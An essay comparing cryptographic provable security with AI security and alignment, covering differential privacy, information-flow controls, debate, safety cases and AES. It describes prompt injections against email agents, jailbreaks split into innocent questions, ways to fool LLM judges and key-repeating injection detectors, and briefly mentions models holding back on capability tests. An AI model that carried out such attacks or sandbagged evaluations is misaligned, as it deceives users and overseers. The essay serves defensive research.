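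A classifier certified as robust to small input changes can still be wrong. One that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust, as is one that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Attackers can also make larger changes than the certificate covers. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes this kind of robustness as necessary but not sufficient for security.

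For chatbots, it is hard to say which changes to a prompt are small. Adding "not" to a sentence adds three letters and reverses the meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. A model also meets the definition of robustness at a given prompt if it explains how to build a bomb when asked directly and still explains it after the user misspells a word. Developers want the model to withhold the instructions whatever the prompt, and that requirement doesn't depend on how close the prompt is to some original.

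### Differential privacy

Models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any single record can affect the outcome. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

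When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so someone who examines the model learns little about whether a particular record was in the data. Many users adopt a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny constant to the right-hand side.

A survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question shows how differential privacy works. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone whose true answer is "no" says it with probability ¼. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Anyone who says "yes" can plausibly deny that it was their true answer, but the surveyor can still estimate the true share, although less accurately than from honest answers. When developers train a model with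 differential privacy, they limit the influence of each record and add random noise, which also reduces accuracy.

Differential privacy can be described with a game between an adversary and a referee. The adversary supplies all but one of the training records, along with two candidates for the last one. The referee picks a candidate by coin toss, trains the model on the completed dataset, and gives the model to the adversary, who guesses which candidate was used. If the training method is ε-differentially private, the adversary guesses correctly with probability at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

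Villa and colleagues use this game to argue that confidential training data and useful models are fundamentally at odds. Suppose a classifier learns from *n* labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and no adversary wins the game with probability above ½ + α. Swapping the label on one training picture can then change the classifier's chance of labelling a new picture "correctly" by at most 2α, because a bigger change would help an adversary win. Swapping all *n* labels, one after another, can change it by at most 2*n*α. But a classifier trained on fully swapped labels should be as reliable at calling cats "dog" as the original was at calling them "cat". If the original was right with probability *p*, the new one is right with probability 1 − *p*. The difference, 2*p* − 1, cannot exceed 2*n*α, and so

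*p* ≤ ½ + *n*α

If α is as small as cryptographers would like, say 2⁻⁴⁰, then even with a million pictures the classifier is right at most 50.0001% of the time, which is almost no better than chance.

The conflict is much milder at the privacy strengths used in practice. With ε = 1, α can be as large as 0.23, and the bound exceeds 1 once there are three pictures, so it rules out nothing. The proof also assumes that the method learns equally well whichever animal is called "cat", which is doubtful for a language model that has already learned the word. The argument does show that a useful model cannot also give every training record cryptographic-strength privacy.

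Differential privacy also does not prevent most harms. A model can satisfy it and still explain how to make a nerve agent, since it did not learn how from any single record. It can also reveal a secret that appears in many records. Rando and colleagues add that text from the internet does not divide neatly into records. A model may have learned much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and fan discussions without training on the book.

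### Information-flow rules for agents

An agent that reads email may receive a message telling it to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. These attacks, called prompt injections, can work because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Information-flow rules are meant to limit the damage without relying on the model to detect the attack.

Villa and colleagues describe a system of this kind called FIDES, which attaches labels to every piece of data. One label records how confidential the data is, and another whether its origin is trusted. In the simplest case the levels can be ranked, for instance public = 0 and secret = 1, or trusted = 0 and untrusted = 1. Anything computed from several inputs gets the most restrictive of their labels:

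label(*y*) = max(label(*x*₁), …, label(*x*ₖ))

A fixed rule then checks the labels before each action. It might let the agent send a message only if the recipient is allowed to see the content and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. The stranger's email is untrusted, so the rule blocks the transfer even if the email completely deceives the model. The check is ordinary software, and its guarantee holds whatever the model does.

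But people have to write the labels and rules by hand, and a mistake in either will let through something that should be blocked. When a plan breaks a rule, FIDES tries another plan or stops, and Villa and colleagues found it unclear how often it stops. Another system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each task, which saves the manual work but relies on that model being safe.

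An agent can also do harm without breaking any information-flow rule. If its user asks it to write abusive messages to a neighbour, the instruction comes from a trusted source and the messages contain nothing secret. A badly wrong summary of a medical report also breaks no such rule if it is shown only to the patient.

### The specification in provably safe AI

Some researchers hope to prove that a powerful AI system as a whole meets a safety specification. Such a proof is only as good as the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the danger of a flawed specification with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. A foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours.

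The paper proposes to work with an imperfect specification by considering many readings of it. A guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates each plausible reading, and would block the action if any of these probabilities exceeded a threshold. This might have saved Midas, because at least one plausible reading of his wish excluded his daughter. But someone still has to decide which readings are plausible. If they include too many, the guardrail will block a surgical robot from making an incision, because some reading will count cutting a patient as an injury.

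Even an exact specification would not make checking automatic. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no algorithmic guardrail can block every program in a non-trivial dangerous set and no others, though one that also blocks some harmless programs could still be possible.

### A young field or a harder subject

Cryptographers once lacked definitions too, and Villa and colleagues think AI security is now at a similar stage, where researchers need time and the right idea. Aaronson's account of alignment is partly consistent with this view. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) wrote that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory to make progress, and that alignment had neither until very recently. By his talk in October 2025, the field had data and he described its progress as almost entirely empirical, but he was still looking for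 the theory.

Some harms become easy to define when an AI system takes actions instead of just producing text. If a prompt injection tells an agent to send an email to the attacker, a test program can check whether the email went out, so the function that Carlini asked for exists for that particular harm. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can measure the success of such attacks precisely in simulated environments.

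A definition can be useful without covering everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that omissions make a specification unsafe only if optimising for it can lead to behaviour that violates the intended requirements. The chosen-plaintext game ignores power consumption and allows a cipher to reveal a message's length, but cryptographers still learn a lot from it.

Other researchers think the subject itself is the obstacle. Schwinn and colleagues argue that what counts as harmful varies with context, culture and personal values. Developers also set different goals for their models. For example, some tests count it as a security failure if an attacker gets a model to reproduce copyrighted text, but some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may copy text for ordinary users as well. A poor score may then reflect a different policy rather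 than a weak defence, and more mathematics would not settle which policy is right.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that people use machine learning where they cannot list all the rules for a task, and for the same reason cannot make the resulting system safe. This does not follow, because some limits on a task can be easy to specify even when the task itself is impossible to specify. Nobody can list the rules for playing chess brilliantly, but a few pages are enough to define an illegal move, and a simple program can stop a chess engine from making one.

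*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes a more moderate position. It attributes the problem to specifications that stay fixed, and does not claim that values are impossible to represent formally. Developers could revise the definition as values changed, which would at least partly answer Goldwasser's complaint about a moving target. They would then have to repeat any proof that depended on the old definition.

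A comparison with semantic security suggests one reason formal safety properties are hard to define for AI systems. Goldwasser and Micali's definition protects every fact about a message, so they never had to decide which facts were sensitive. This works because the receiver has a key and the eavesdropper does not, so the same ciphertext can be useful to one and worthless to the other. A public chatbot usually has nothing like this key. A chemistry student and a poisoner can type the same question and will read the same answer. A model that refused to tell anyone anything would be harmless but useless, so the developer has to separate good content from bad.

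The field's youth convincingly explains the missing definitions of leaks and unauthorised actions, where a designer can specify who may see what or who may order what. It explains the missing definition of harmful content much less convincingly. Part of that problem is still the form of the definition. Rando and colleagues mention that a user can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, and φ, which evaluates one exchange at a time, might approve every answer. A better predicate could evaluate the whole series, just as cryptographic games allow many requests, but it would still need a standard for when the answers add up to something harmful.

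### Recognising harm without a formula

People can often confirm individual failures of an AI system without a definition of harm. For example, a chatbot clearly should not give a teenager a recipe for a nerve agent, and no theorem is needed to see this. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating an attack is valuable when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can quantify "harmfulness".

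However, human judgement is less dependable than the example suggests. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Raters also disagree about borderline answers, such as one that agrees to help but gets the chemistry wrong.

People are also too slow to judge the many thousands of answers that an automated attack may produce, so researchers use another language model as the judge. Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attacker may also fool the judge. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer builds the judge into the product and blocks every answer it flags, so the product gets a perfect score from that judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which model judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.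 Newer models are probably better at this, but even a very good judge would have trouble with rare failures. Suppose 100 answers out of 100,000 are harmful, and the judge is wrong 1% of the time in either direction. It will flag 99 of the harmful answers and 999 harmless ones. This greatly helps a person looking for failures, who has about 1,100 answers to read instead of 100,000, but anyone who used the share of flagged answers as the failure rate would overestimate it about elevenfold.

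Recognition also works only on answers that somebody has seen, whereas a security proof needs a condition that also covers answers nobody has read. Rando and colleagues discuss the hope that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to allow the label "guacamole" for some pictures, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives. That goal is simpler to state, but the same instructions can appear as a story, a table or a set of answers to separate questions, and somebody still has to specify which of these count.

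Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to test one type of harm at a time instead of averaging toxicity, unfairness and copyright infringement into a single score. Rando and colleagues also suggest setting exact but artificial problems, such as stopping jailbreaks that only add a fixed-length prefix to a prompt. Such problems limit what the attacker may do, as cryptographers' definitions do, but they do not define the harm. A model that passed could still fail against a longer prefix, but researchers could agree on which attacks a claim of safety covered.

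## Reductions and hardness assumptions

A security definition covers attacks nobody has invented yet, so cryptographers cannot show that a scheme meets it just by trying attacks. Ideally they would prove that no efficient attack exists, but *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) explains that theoretical computer scientists do not yet have the tools to do this. Such a proof would also resolve an open question by showing that P does not equal NP, because if the two were equal, every practical cipher would have an efficient attack.

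Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure if a chosen problem cannot be solved with feasible effort. Their belief that it cannot be is called a hardness assumption. The proof, called a reduction, shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem.

### An attacker inside a solver

A reduction is a recipe for a program, the solver, which uses an attacker on the scheme as a subroutine. The person who writes the recipe does not need to know how the attacker works. The solver proceeds like this:

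1. It receives an instance of the hard problem.
2. It starts the attacker in what looks like the ordinary security game, but hides the problem instance in the public key or the ciphertexts.
3. It answers the attacker's requests as the referee would, although it does not know the referee's secrets.
4. It turns the attacker's final guess into an answer to the problem.

If the attacker beats chance by a noticeable margin, so does the solver. So if no feasible solver exists, no feasible attacker does either. The second and third steps take most of the work. An attacker that could detect the imitation might behave differently in it, and then its success in the real game would be of no use to the solver.

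One problem cryptographers use in this way involves powers of a fixed number *g*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If *g* = 2, the prime is 23, and the secret exponents are *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, then *g*ˣ is 8, *g*ʸ is 9 (the remainder of 32), and *g*ˣʸ is 16. The problem is to tell, given 8, 9 and a third number, whether the third number is *g*ˣʸ or a random power of *g*. With numbers this small, anyone can list all the powers and check. With a well-chosen prime of more than 600 digits, nobody knows a feasible method. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, or DDH, is that none exists.

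ElGamal encryption uses these powers. The receiver keeps *x* secret and publishes *g*ˣ. To send a message *M*, written as a power of *g*, the sender picks a random *y* and sends *g*ʸ together with *M* · *g*ˣʸ. The receiver computes *g*ˣʸ from *g*ʸ and *x*, and divides it out to recover *M*.

Suppose an attacker wins the two-message game against ElGamal 60% of the time. The solver receives *g*ˣ, *g*ʸ and a third number *Z*. It gives the attacker *g*ˣ as the public key, waits for the two messages, picks one by coin toss, and returns *g*ʸ together with *Z* times that message. If *Z* is *g*ˣʸ, this is a genuine ElGamal ciphertext and the attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time. If *Z* is a random power of *g*, the product is also a random power of *g* whichever message was picked, so the attacker is right only half the time. The solver answers "*Z* is *g*ˣʸ" whenever the attacker guesses correctly,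 so it gives this answer in 60% of the cases where it is true and 50% of the cases where it is false. Under the DDH assumption, no feasible program can do this.

### What makes an assumption worth having

Anyone can "prove" a scheme secure by assuming nobody can break it, so the value of a reduction depends on the assumption. DDH takes a few lines to state and mentions no messages, keys or users. Judson and Feigenbaum call such assumptions separable, because their truth does not depend on what people use them for. A mathematician can study DDH without caring whether the scheme protects bank transfers or private chats.

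An assumption should also be easy to refute if it is false. Anyone who doubts DDH can write a program that distinguishes the two cases and let others run it. Such a program is easy to write for some choices of *g*. If the powers of *g* include every remainder from 1 up to the prime minus 1, a quick calculation shows whether each exponent is even or odd. The exponent *xy* is odd only if *x* and *y* are both odd, so a third number that breaks this rule cannot be *g*ˣʸ. Cryptographers avoid the problem by choosing a *g* whose powers form a smaller set, like the 11 powers of 2 in the example.

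Many schemes can rely on the same assumption, so each failed attempt to refute it adds to the confidence in all of them. But a successful refutation would undermine them all at once. Judson and Feigenbaum describe this as a continual threat to cryptography, since a single inspired idea could refute an assumption that deployed systems rely on.

### Counter mode in numbers

A reduction can also show how much security a scheme loses with use. In counter mode, for example, the sender XORs the message with a sequence of encrypted counter values. If the encrypted values were truly random, the ciphertext would be random too and would reveal only the message's length.

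The assumption is that no feasible program can distinguish the cipher with a random key from a "random function", which answers every new input with a fresh random block. The program submits inputs to a box containing one of the two and tries to tell which one it is. In their proof, Bellare and Rogaway build a solver *B* for this problem from any attacker *A* on counter mode.

*B* first picks a random bit *b*. Whenever *A* submits a pair of messages, *B* chooses the first or the second according to *b*, sends the next counter values to the box, XORs the box's outputs with the chosen message and returns the result to *A*. If *A* guesses *b* correctly, *B* outputs "cipher". Otherwise it outputs "random function".

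When the box contains the cipher, *A* is playing the genuine game and guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½Adv(*A*). When it contains a random function, *A* has no information about *b* and is right with probability ½. The advantage of *B* is the difference between these probabilities, or ½Adv(*A*), and so

Adv(*A*) = 2 · Adv(*B*)

The textbook states this as an upper bound on Adv(*A*). *B* takes hardly any longer than *A* and makes one request to the box for each message block, so the reduction loses almost no efficiency. It turns an attacker with an advantage of 0.2 against counter mode into a program with an advantage of 0.1 against the cipher.

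How large can the advantage of *B* be if the cipher has no weaknesses? It cannot be zero, because a block cipher never turns two different inputs into the same output (the receiver could not decrypt it if it did), but a random function sometimes will. *B* can simply watch for repeats. Let *n* be the number of bits in a block and *q* the number of blocks. The second output of a random function equals the first with probability 1/2ⁿ, the third equals one of the first two with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, and so on. The chance of any repeat is therefore at most

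(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*q* − 1))/2ⁿ = *q*(*q* − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹

which is very nearly *q*²/2ⁿ⁺¹. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, prove that the difference between a random function and a randomly chosen cipher-like one can never give a program more advantage than this. The same arithmetic explains why a room of only 23 people has an even chance of a shared birthday, so cryptographers call it the birthday bound.

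*New Blockcipher Modes of Operation* (2006) bounds the attacker's advantage against counter mode at *q*(*q* − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ for *q* blocks of *n* bits, provided the cipher is secure, and notes that a known attack reaches this bound. AES has 128-bit blocks, so after 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes, the bound is about 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁹ = 2⁻⁴⁹, less than one in 500 trillion. Older ciphers such as triple DES have 64-bit blocks. After 2³² blocks, or only 34 gigabytes, their bound is about 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁵ = ½, which is too high to guarantee much security.

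If each message starts from a random counter value instead, Bellare and Rogaway add another *q*²/2ⁿ⁺¹ to allow for overlapping runs. For a terabyte encrypted with AES in a billion one-kilobyte messages, they calculate that the attacker's advantage is at most 2⁻⁵⁵, assuming that nobody can distinguish AES from a random function much better than by watching for repeats. At 2⁶⁴ blocks, the bound passes 1 and guarantees nothing.

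Bhargavan and Leurent (2016) showed in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers* that people had been ignoring this limit on the public internet. They attacked web connections that used triple DES in CBC mode, which has a similar birthday limit. In CBC mode, each input to the cipher is a message block XORed with the previous ciphertext block. If two ciphertext blocks are equal, their inputs were equal too, so the XOR of the two message blocks equals the XOR of the two previous ciphertext blocks, which the attacker can see. If one message block is a standard piece of a web request and the other is part of a secret, the attacker can calculate that part.

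Engineers had dismissed this because the attacker had to know some of the plaintext and would learn only a few secret bits per gigabyte. But a browser can send the same secret repeatedly. In their demonstrations, Bhargavan and Leurent captured about 785 gigabytes, or roughly 2³⁶·⁵ blocks, in 19 to 38 hours. On the web connection they recovered a session cookie, the string a website uses to recognise a logged-in user. The attack, named *Sweet32*, works even if the cipher has no weakness. AES would have to encrypt about 300 million terabytes under one key before repeats became as likely as they are with triple DES after 34 gigabytes.

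### Where the proofs stop

The counter-mode proof shows that the mode is secure if AES is, but no reduction bases the security of AES on another problem. Nobody has shown that breaking AES would mean solving a problem that mathematicians study independently, such as factoring large numbers. The same is true of SHA-256 and SHA-3, the common hash functions, which condense a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Cryptographers can build ciphers and hash functions with such reductions, but these are far slower. People trust AES because of its design and because years of public attempts to break it have failed.

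This weakens the claim that cryptography rests on well-studied mathematical problems, since AES encrypts most of the web's traffic. The assumption about AES is still short and refutable, and it supports many schemes. A designer who relies on it also knows that any flaw must be in AES, because the proof rules out flaws in the mode, such as the one in ECB. Bellare and Rogaway compare a good mode to a recipe that produces a good meal from good ingredients, and say that bad ingredients are the user's own problem.

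Even a sound assumption can fail for the particular numbers a standard prescribes. Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random-looking bits, specified two points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who generated the points together could know a hidden relation between them and use it to predict the output, even if finding that relation was hard for everyone else. Judson and Feigenbaum write that this almost certainly happened, and researchers widely believe that the NSA put in the back door.

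Many proofs for practical schemes also replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function whose outputs are completely random. Real hash functions are short public programs, and researchers have constructed artificial schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Nobody has found this failure in an ordinary scheme that people use, so cryptographers accept such proofs as good evidence, although some have always objected.

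### Loose proofs and wrong ones

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes published the best-known criticism of provable security, *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007). They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography, and that it leads to confusing and misleading papers.

One of their complaints is about loose reductions, which turn even a very good attacker into only a very poor solver. An example is the signature scheme full-domain hash. The signer hashes the message to a large number and uses the private RSA key to compute that number's *e*-th root, modulo the public number *n*. Anyone can check the root by raising it to the power *e*.

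In the proof, the solver must find the *e*-th root of a given number without the private key. It runs a forger and, because this is a random-oracle proof, supplies the hash values the forger requests. For every message but one, it picks a root first and returns that root's *e*-th power as the hash, so it can sign the message if asked. For the remaining message, chosen at random, it returns the number whose root it needs. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the root.

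But a forger might compute 2⁶⁰ hashes on its own machine. The solver then succeeds only once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, even if the forger never fails. To rule out the forger, one has to assume that nobody can find the root with even this tiny probability, which would require much longer keys than people use. Jean-Sébastien Coron later improved the proof so that the loss depends on the number of messages the victim signs, which is usually far smaller. The scheme stayed the same and was probably secure all along, but the theorem guaranteed much less for the usual key lengths than "provably secure" suggests.

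Some proofs are wrong. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of padding messages before RSA encryption, with what readers took to be a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. OAEP became the standard replacement for the format that Bleichenbacher attacked. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof and showed that no argument of the same kind could fill it. Other cryptographers soon found a different proof that works for RSA, with a looser reduction.

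Nobody had an attack on OAEP with RSA, so its users lost only confidence, but OCB2 was broken. Rogaway published this authenticated encryption scheme with a security proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another. Others extended the attack to recover whole plaintexts. These attacks work with any block cipher, however strong. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traced the failure to a component that is secure only if the scheme follows certain rules when calling it. OCB2 sometimes broke these rules, and the proof had overlooked this.

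Such mistakes are easy to make. *Pseudorandom Functions* includes an exercise in disproving a claim that sounds obviously true. Two students trying to prove the birthday bound claim that an adversary behaves the same when facing a random permutation (a random function that never repeats an output) as it does when facing an ordinary random function in the runs where no output repeats.

One-bit blocks are enough to show the mistake. The adversary queries 0. If the output is 0, it stops and returns 1. Otherwise, it queries 1 and then returns 0. With a random permutation, it returns 1 half the time. With a random function, half of all runs stop after the first query, a quarter make a second query and get a different output, and a quarter make a second query and get the same output again. Among the runs without a repeated output, two thirds return 1. The students forgot that the adversary can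 decide, after seeing the first output, whether to make a second query.

Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, defended provable security in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), where he wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer Koblitz and Menezes at all and accused them of misunderstanding theoretical research. Defenders can also reply that a loose proof still shows that a scheme has no structural flaw like the one in ECB, and that its looseness is a number others can try to reduce. A written proof also gives critics definite steps to check for errors. The cryptographers who broke OCB2 identified the step that failed, proposed provable repairs, and confirmed that the scheme's other versions, OCB1 and OCB3, were not affected. Researchers now also use computers to check some proofs.

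I don't take much comfort from the last two replies in the case of OCB2, because the error went undetected for 14 years in a scheme by one of the field's most careful authors.

 A proof is only as good as the checking it gets, and checking other people's proofs is slow work that earns little credit.

### The missing assumption for AI agents

AI developers have no such security proofs and no obvious assumption to base them on. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, write that every provable defence starts from a security assumption. In cryptography, this might be the hardness of factoring. In computer security, it is usually a trusted component that attackers cannot tamper with, such as hardware that prevents code from running in memory reserved for data. They conclude that it is unclear what the assumption could be for AI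 agents.

The obvious component on which to base a security proof is the model itself, but its behaviour is probabilistic. Training a model never to do something works only some of the time, at a rate that depends on the inputs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to memory protection that works 99% of the time, which an attacker would defeat by using the other 1%. They think building provable defences on such a component may be impossible. They also want any such defence to withstand attackers with unlimited computing power, which is more than practical ciphers can do, so a weaker goal might be easier to reach.

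Suppose a developer assumed that no feasible search finds a prompt that makes a certain model give bomb-making instructions. The assumption is short, but it is hard to refute cleanly without an exact definition of such instructions. It also concerns a single model, which the developer may replace within months, so research on it would help little with the next model. People have already found such prompts for most models.

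Adding a secret key to an AI defence does not by itself make the defence secure. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss a defence against prompt injection in which a second model receives a secret key, an instruction to repeat it, and then the suspicious text. If instructions in the text distract the model, it fails to repeat the key and the system raises an alarm. The method caught nearly all existing attacks. But the key and the attacker's text are in the same prompt, so an attacker can write text that makes the model both repeat the key and carry out the injected task. Recovering a cipher's key from ciphertexts is believed to be hard, but no comparable hardness assumption protects a key in a prompt.

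A few researchers have tried to write a real reduction for machine learning. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) wanted an image classifier that attackers could not fool with small changes to a picture. They split the classes at random into two groups, for example cats and trucks against dogs and ships, and trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. They repeated this with many different secret splits, which gave each class its own pattern of expected answers. The system chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the classifiers' actual answers, or declines to answer if none is close enough.

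With 100 such classifiers, the patterns of two classes differ in about 50 places. If the system tolerates 10 wrong answers, an attacker must flip at least 30 of those 50 classifiers with a single change to the picture, without knowing the splits. Shi and colleagues prove that anyone who can do this can also find a change that fools one random classifier almost every time. They assume that no such change exists.

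The structure is the same as in cryptography, but the assumption is new and concerns only this type of classifier. Shi and colleagues supported it by testing two known attacks on a standard set of small images. The proof also requires the attacker to submit all its questions before seeing any answers, whereas some real attacks choose each of 10,000 or more questions based on earlier answers. The assumption was at least separate from the full system and simpler to test, as a reduction is supposed to make it.

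Established hardness assumptions do appear in AI safety, but they can work against the defender. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, uses them to prove limits on filters outside a model.

### Debate between models

The closest thing to a reduction in alignment research is probably debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models, both trained to win, give competing answers to a question and criticise each other in turn, and a human judge decides which was more truthful and useful. The hope is that a person who cannot check the whole answer can still check the one small step on which the debaters end up disagreeing.

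Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about idealised debates that in effect reduces a hard question to many easy ones. A judge with limited computing power and a single adviser can settle questions whose answers have short proofs, the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes questions such as who wins certain board games with perfect play.

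Debate assumes that the judge is right about the small steps and that training produces debaters that play well enough for the honest side to win. Researchers can test the first assumption on questions with known answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about stories they had not read, while two models that had read them argued for different answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. This result is encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story, which gave the judges firm evidence. The 88% is also an average over ordinary questions, and a model trained to win might look for the steps that people misjudge.

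The original theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which hides another problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. The honest debater can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime. But to win, it has to identify which of the thousand claims is false, and for that it may have to factor the number. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either, but it doesn't need to, because the hardness of factoring may keep the honest debater from finding it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

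Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each of these a probability instead of finding the false one. The prover then picks a claim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one a person can judge. An estimator that cannot locate an error can lower the probability of every claim a little, and a prover that cannot locate the error either has no good way to exploit this. Under certain assumptions, the honest side can win with about as much computing as its opponent.

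One of these is a stability assumption, which requires that tiny changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number fails this condition. If exactly one of the thousand claims is false, the estimator might reasonably give each a probability of 99.9%, but raising them all to 100% would imply that the number is prime. The guarantee therefore covers only questions that have a stable argument. Nobody knows how many important questions have one, and unlike DDH, the assumption must be checked separately for each kind of question.

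### Safety cases

To justify releasing a system, developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case divides a main claim into narrower claims until each rests on something people can inspect, such as a test result. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several kinds of argument for AI developers. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try.

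Each step in a chain of reductions follows by logic, so only the final assumption is open to doubt. The diagram of a safety case can look much the same, but its steps are judgements. For example, a model's failure on a hundred tests of some dangerous skill supports the claim that it lacks the skill, though the testers may have prompted it badly or the model may have held back.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means it is mostly honest, it will stay honest during use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The debate theorems mainly support the second claim. The others depend on training, monitoring and the company's circumstances. If a reviewer gave each claim a 95% chance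 of being true and treated them as independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 81%.

Safety cases can also be badly wrong, as other industries have learned. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers already assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record. Someone who doubts a reduction can look for the faulty step without knowing anything about its author, but a reviewer of a safety case also has to ask which tests the author chose to run and what the author would have done if those tests had gone badly.

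## Small, fully specified primitives

The proof for counter mode leaves AES as the only remaining source of doubt, so it matters how thoroughly people can examine the cipher. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), which is under fifty pages long, including the worked examples. A competent programmer can write a working version from that document without asking what the designers meant.

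### One byte through one round

AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, arranges the 16 bytes of a message block in a four-by-four grid called the state, filling one column at a time. A short routine turns the key into eleven round keys of 16 bytes each. The cipher XORs the first round key into the state and then repeats four operations:

1. SubBytes replaces each byte with its entry in a fixed table of 256 bytes, called the S-box.
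2. ShiftRows leaves the top row alone and moves the other three rows left by one, two and three places. Bytes that fall off the left end return on the right.
3. MixColumns replaces each column with a fixed combination of its four bytes.
4. AddRoundKey XORs the next round key into the state.

There are ten rounds, and the last one skips MixColumns. The final state is the ciphertext.

The standard includes an example that anyone can follow by hand. It writes each byte as two hexadecimal characters, from 00 to ff. The first byte of the message is 32 and the first byte of the key is 2b, and their XOR is 19. The S-box entry for 19 is d4. This byte is in the top row, so ShiftRows doesn't move it. Its column now contains d4, bf, 5d and 30, and MixColumns computes the new top byte as

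(02 • d4) ⊕ (03 • bf) ⊕ 5d ⊕ 30 = b3 ⊕ da ⊕ 5d ⊕ 30 = 04

where ⊕ means XOR and • is a special multiplication of bytes that the standard also defines. The next round key begins with a0, and 04 ⊕ a0 = a4, so the second round starts with a4. The standard prints the whole state after every operation in all ten rounds. A programmer who gets the wrong ciphertext can look for the first value that differs.

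NIST counts any program that gives the same outputs as AES for the same keys and inputs as an equivalent implementation. Some programs look up the S-box entries, others calculate them, and some processors have circuits for whole rounds. No set of tests can cover all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and block in AES-128, but a simple mistake in implementing such a small design rarely stays hidden. One encryption uses the S-box 200 times, including 40 times to derive the round keys. If one of the 256 entries is wrong, a random test will miss it about 46% of the time, and ten random tests will all miss it only about once in 2,500.

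### Proofs about the parts

A reader can check the purpose of each operation by imagining the cipher without it. Without the S-box, each ciphertext bit would be the XOR of a fixed, publicly known set of message bits and one bit that depends only on the key. An attacker who knew one message and its ciphertext could calculate all these key-dependent bits and decrypt everything else encrypted with the same key. Without ShiftRows, the columns would never mix, and AES would amount to four separate ciphers with four-byte blocks.

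Cryptographers can also prove how quickly a change spreads. Suppose two messages differ in one byte. The S-box never sends two different bytes to the same value, so the bytes still differ after SubBytes. MixColumns combines the four bytes of each column so that changing one input byte always changes all four output bytes. In the next round, ShiftRows moves these four bytes into four different columns, and MixColumns spreads the difference through each column. After two full rounds, the states therefore differ in all 16 bytes, for every key and every such pair of messages.

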